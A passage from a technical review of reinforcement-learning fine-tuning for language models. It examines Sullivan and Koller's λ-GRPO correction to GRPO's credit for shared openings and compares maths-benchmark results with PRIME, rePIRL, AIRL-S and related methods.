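The factor $|\lambda|$ in the formula makes GRPO change common openings more than rare ones, which Sullivan and Koller consider a flaw. In their example, six responses have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. Those three average 0.33, below the group's average of 0.42, so the opening gets an advantage of −0.22, counted three times. The update makes the opening less likely even though it leads to the best response in the group. When a common opening has a positive advantage, the same factor makes the policy repeat it more and explore less.

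Their fix, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of responses that share it. In the ticket example, the shared sentence gets a credit of +1/3 instead of +1. Grouping the responses by shared text added 8 to 10 seconds to a whole training run.

The frequency factor may not be a flaw. The policy gradient weights each opening by how often the policy writes it, because frequent openings contribute more to the average reward. If an opening leads to success less often than the alternatives, lowering its probability is the right immediate step. λ-GRPO gives up this weighting to explore rare openings more, which helps if a rare continuation is much better than the policy's usual ones.

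Sullivan and Koller first tested the fix on an artificial task with this structure. A small model chose left or right four times, and the best path began like several bad ones. Across six versions of the task, the model trained with GRPO ended up choosing the best path between 0% and 40% of the time, and the model trained with λ-GRPO between 36% and 75%.

They then trained two models on maths problems for 1,000 steps, with and without a KL penalty. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

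| Model | KL penalty | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No | 51.8% | 48.4% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | 51.8% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | No | 8.1% | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Yes | 8.1% | 10.0% | 9.7% |

λ-GRPO did better in three of the four settings and reached its best validation accuracy in under half as many steps on average. But the largest gain is over a GRPO run that made the model worse than before training. On MATH-500, λ-GRPO led by 8.0 points without the KL penalty and trailed by 3.2 points with it, which suggests that much of the difference is variation between runs. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their models were small, that they used one training dataset, and that λ-GRPO only partly solves the problem of discarding good responses that share a weak opening.

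Like GRPO, λ-GRPO still learns nothing from a prompt whose responses all fail, the case in which Gan and colleagues bring in a PRM.

The next table compares the main methods. Only rePIRL has a matched comparison with PRIME, in which both trained the same starting models.

| Method | Labels or examples needed | What is updated, and when | Result against training without it | Result against PRIME |
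|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | Right-or-wrong label for each response | PRM, on every batch, after scoring | +2.9 or +4.1 points over RLOO in its own tests; mixed in other teams' tests | – |
| rePIRL | The same labels, plus expert solutions | PRM, on every batch, before scoring | +0.7 and +1.2 points over RLOO in maths, with 16 answers per problem | +1.7 and +1.0 points on the same measure |
| AIRL-S | The same labels, plus a buffer of correct solutions | Discriminator, in alternation with the policy; buffer, periodically | +8.6 points over the starting model; no labels-only run in the main comparison | Higher average than the released PRIME model, but from a different starting model |
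| Off-policy correction | Preferences between the starting policy's responses | Whole-response reward model, every 100,000 samples | +3 to +28 points in win rate on summaries and chat, mostly from the KL change in the one ablation | Not compared |
| λ-GRPO | Right-or-wrong label for each response | No reward model; credit recalculated for every group | −0.2 to +7.4 points over GRPO in maths | Not compared |
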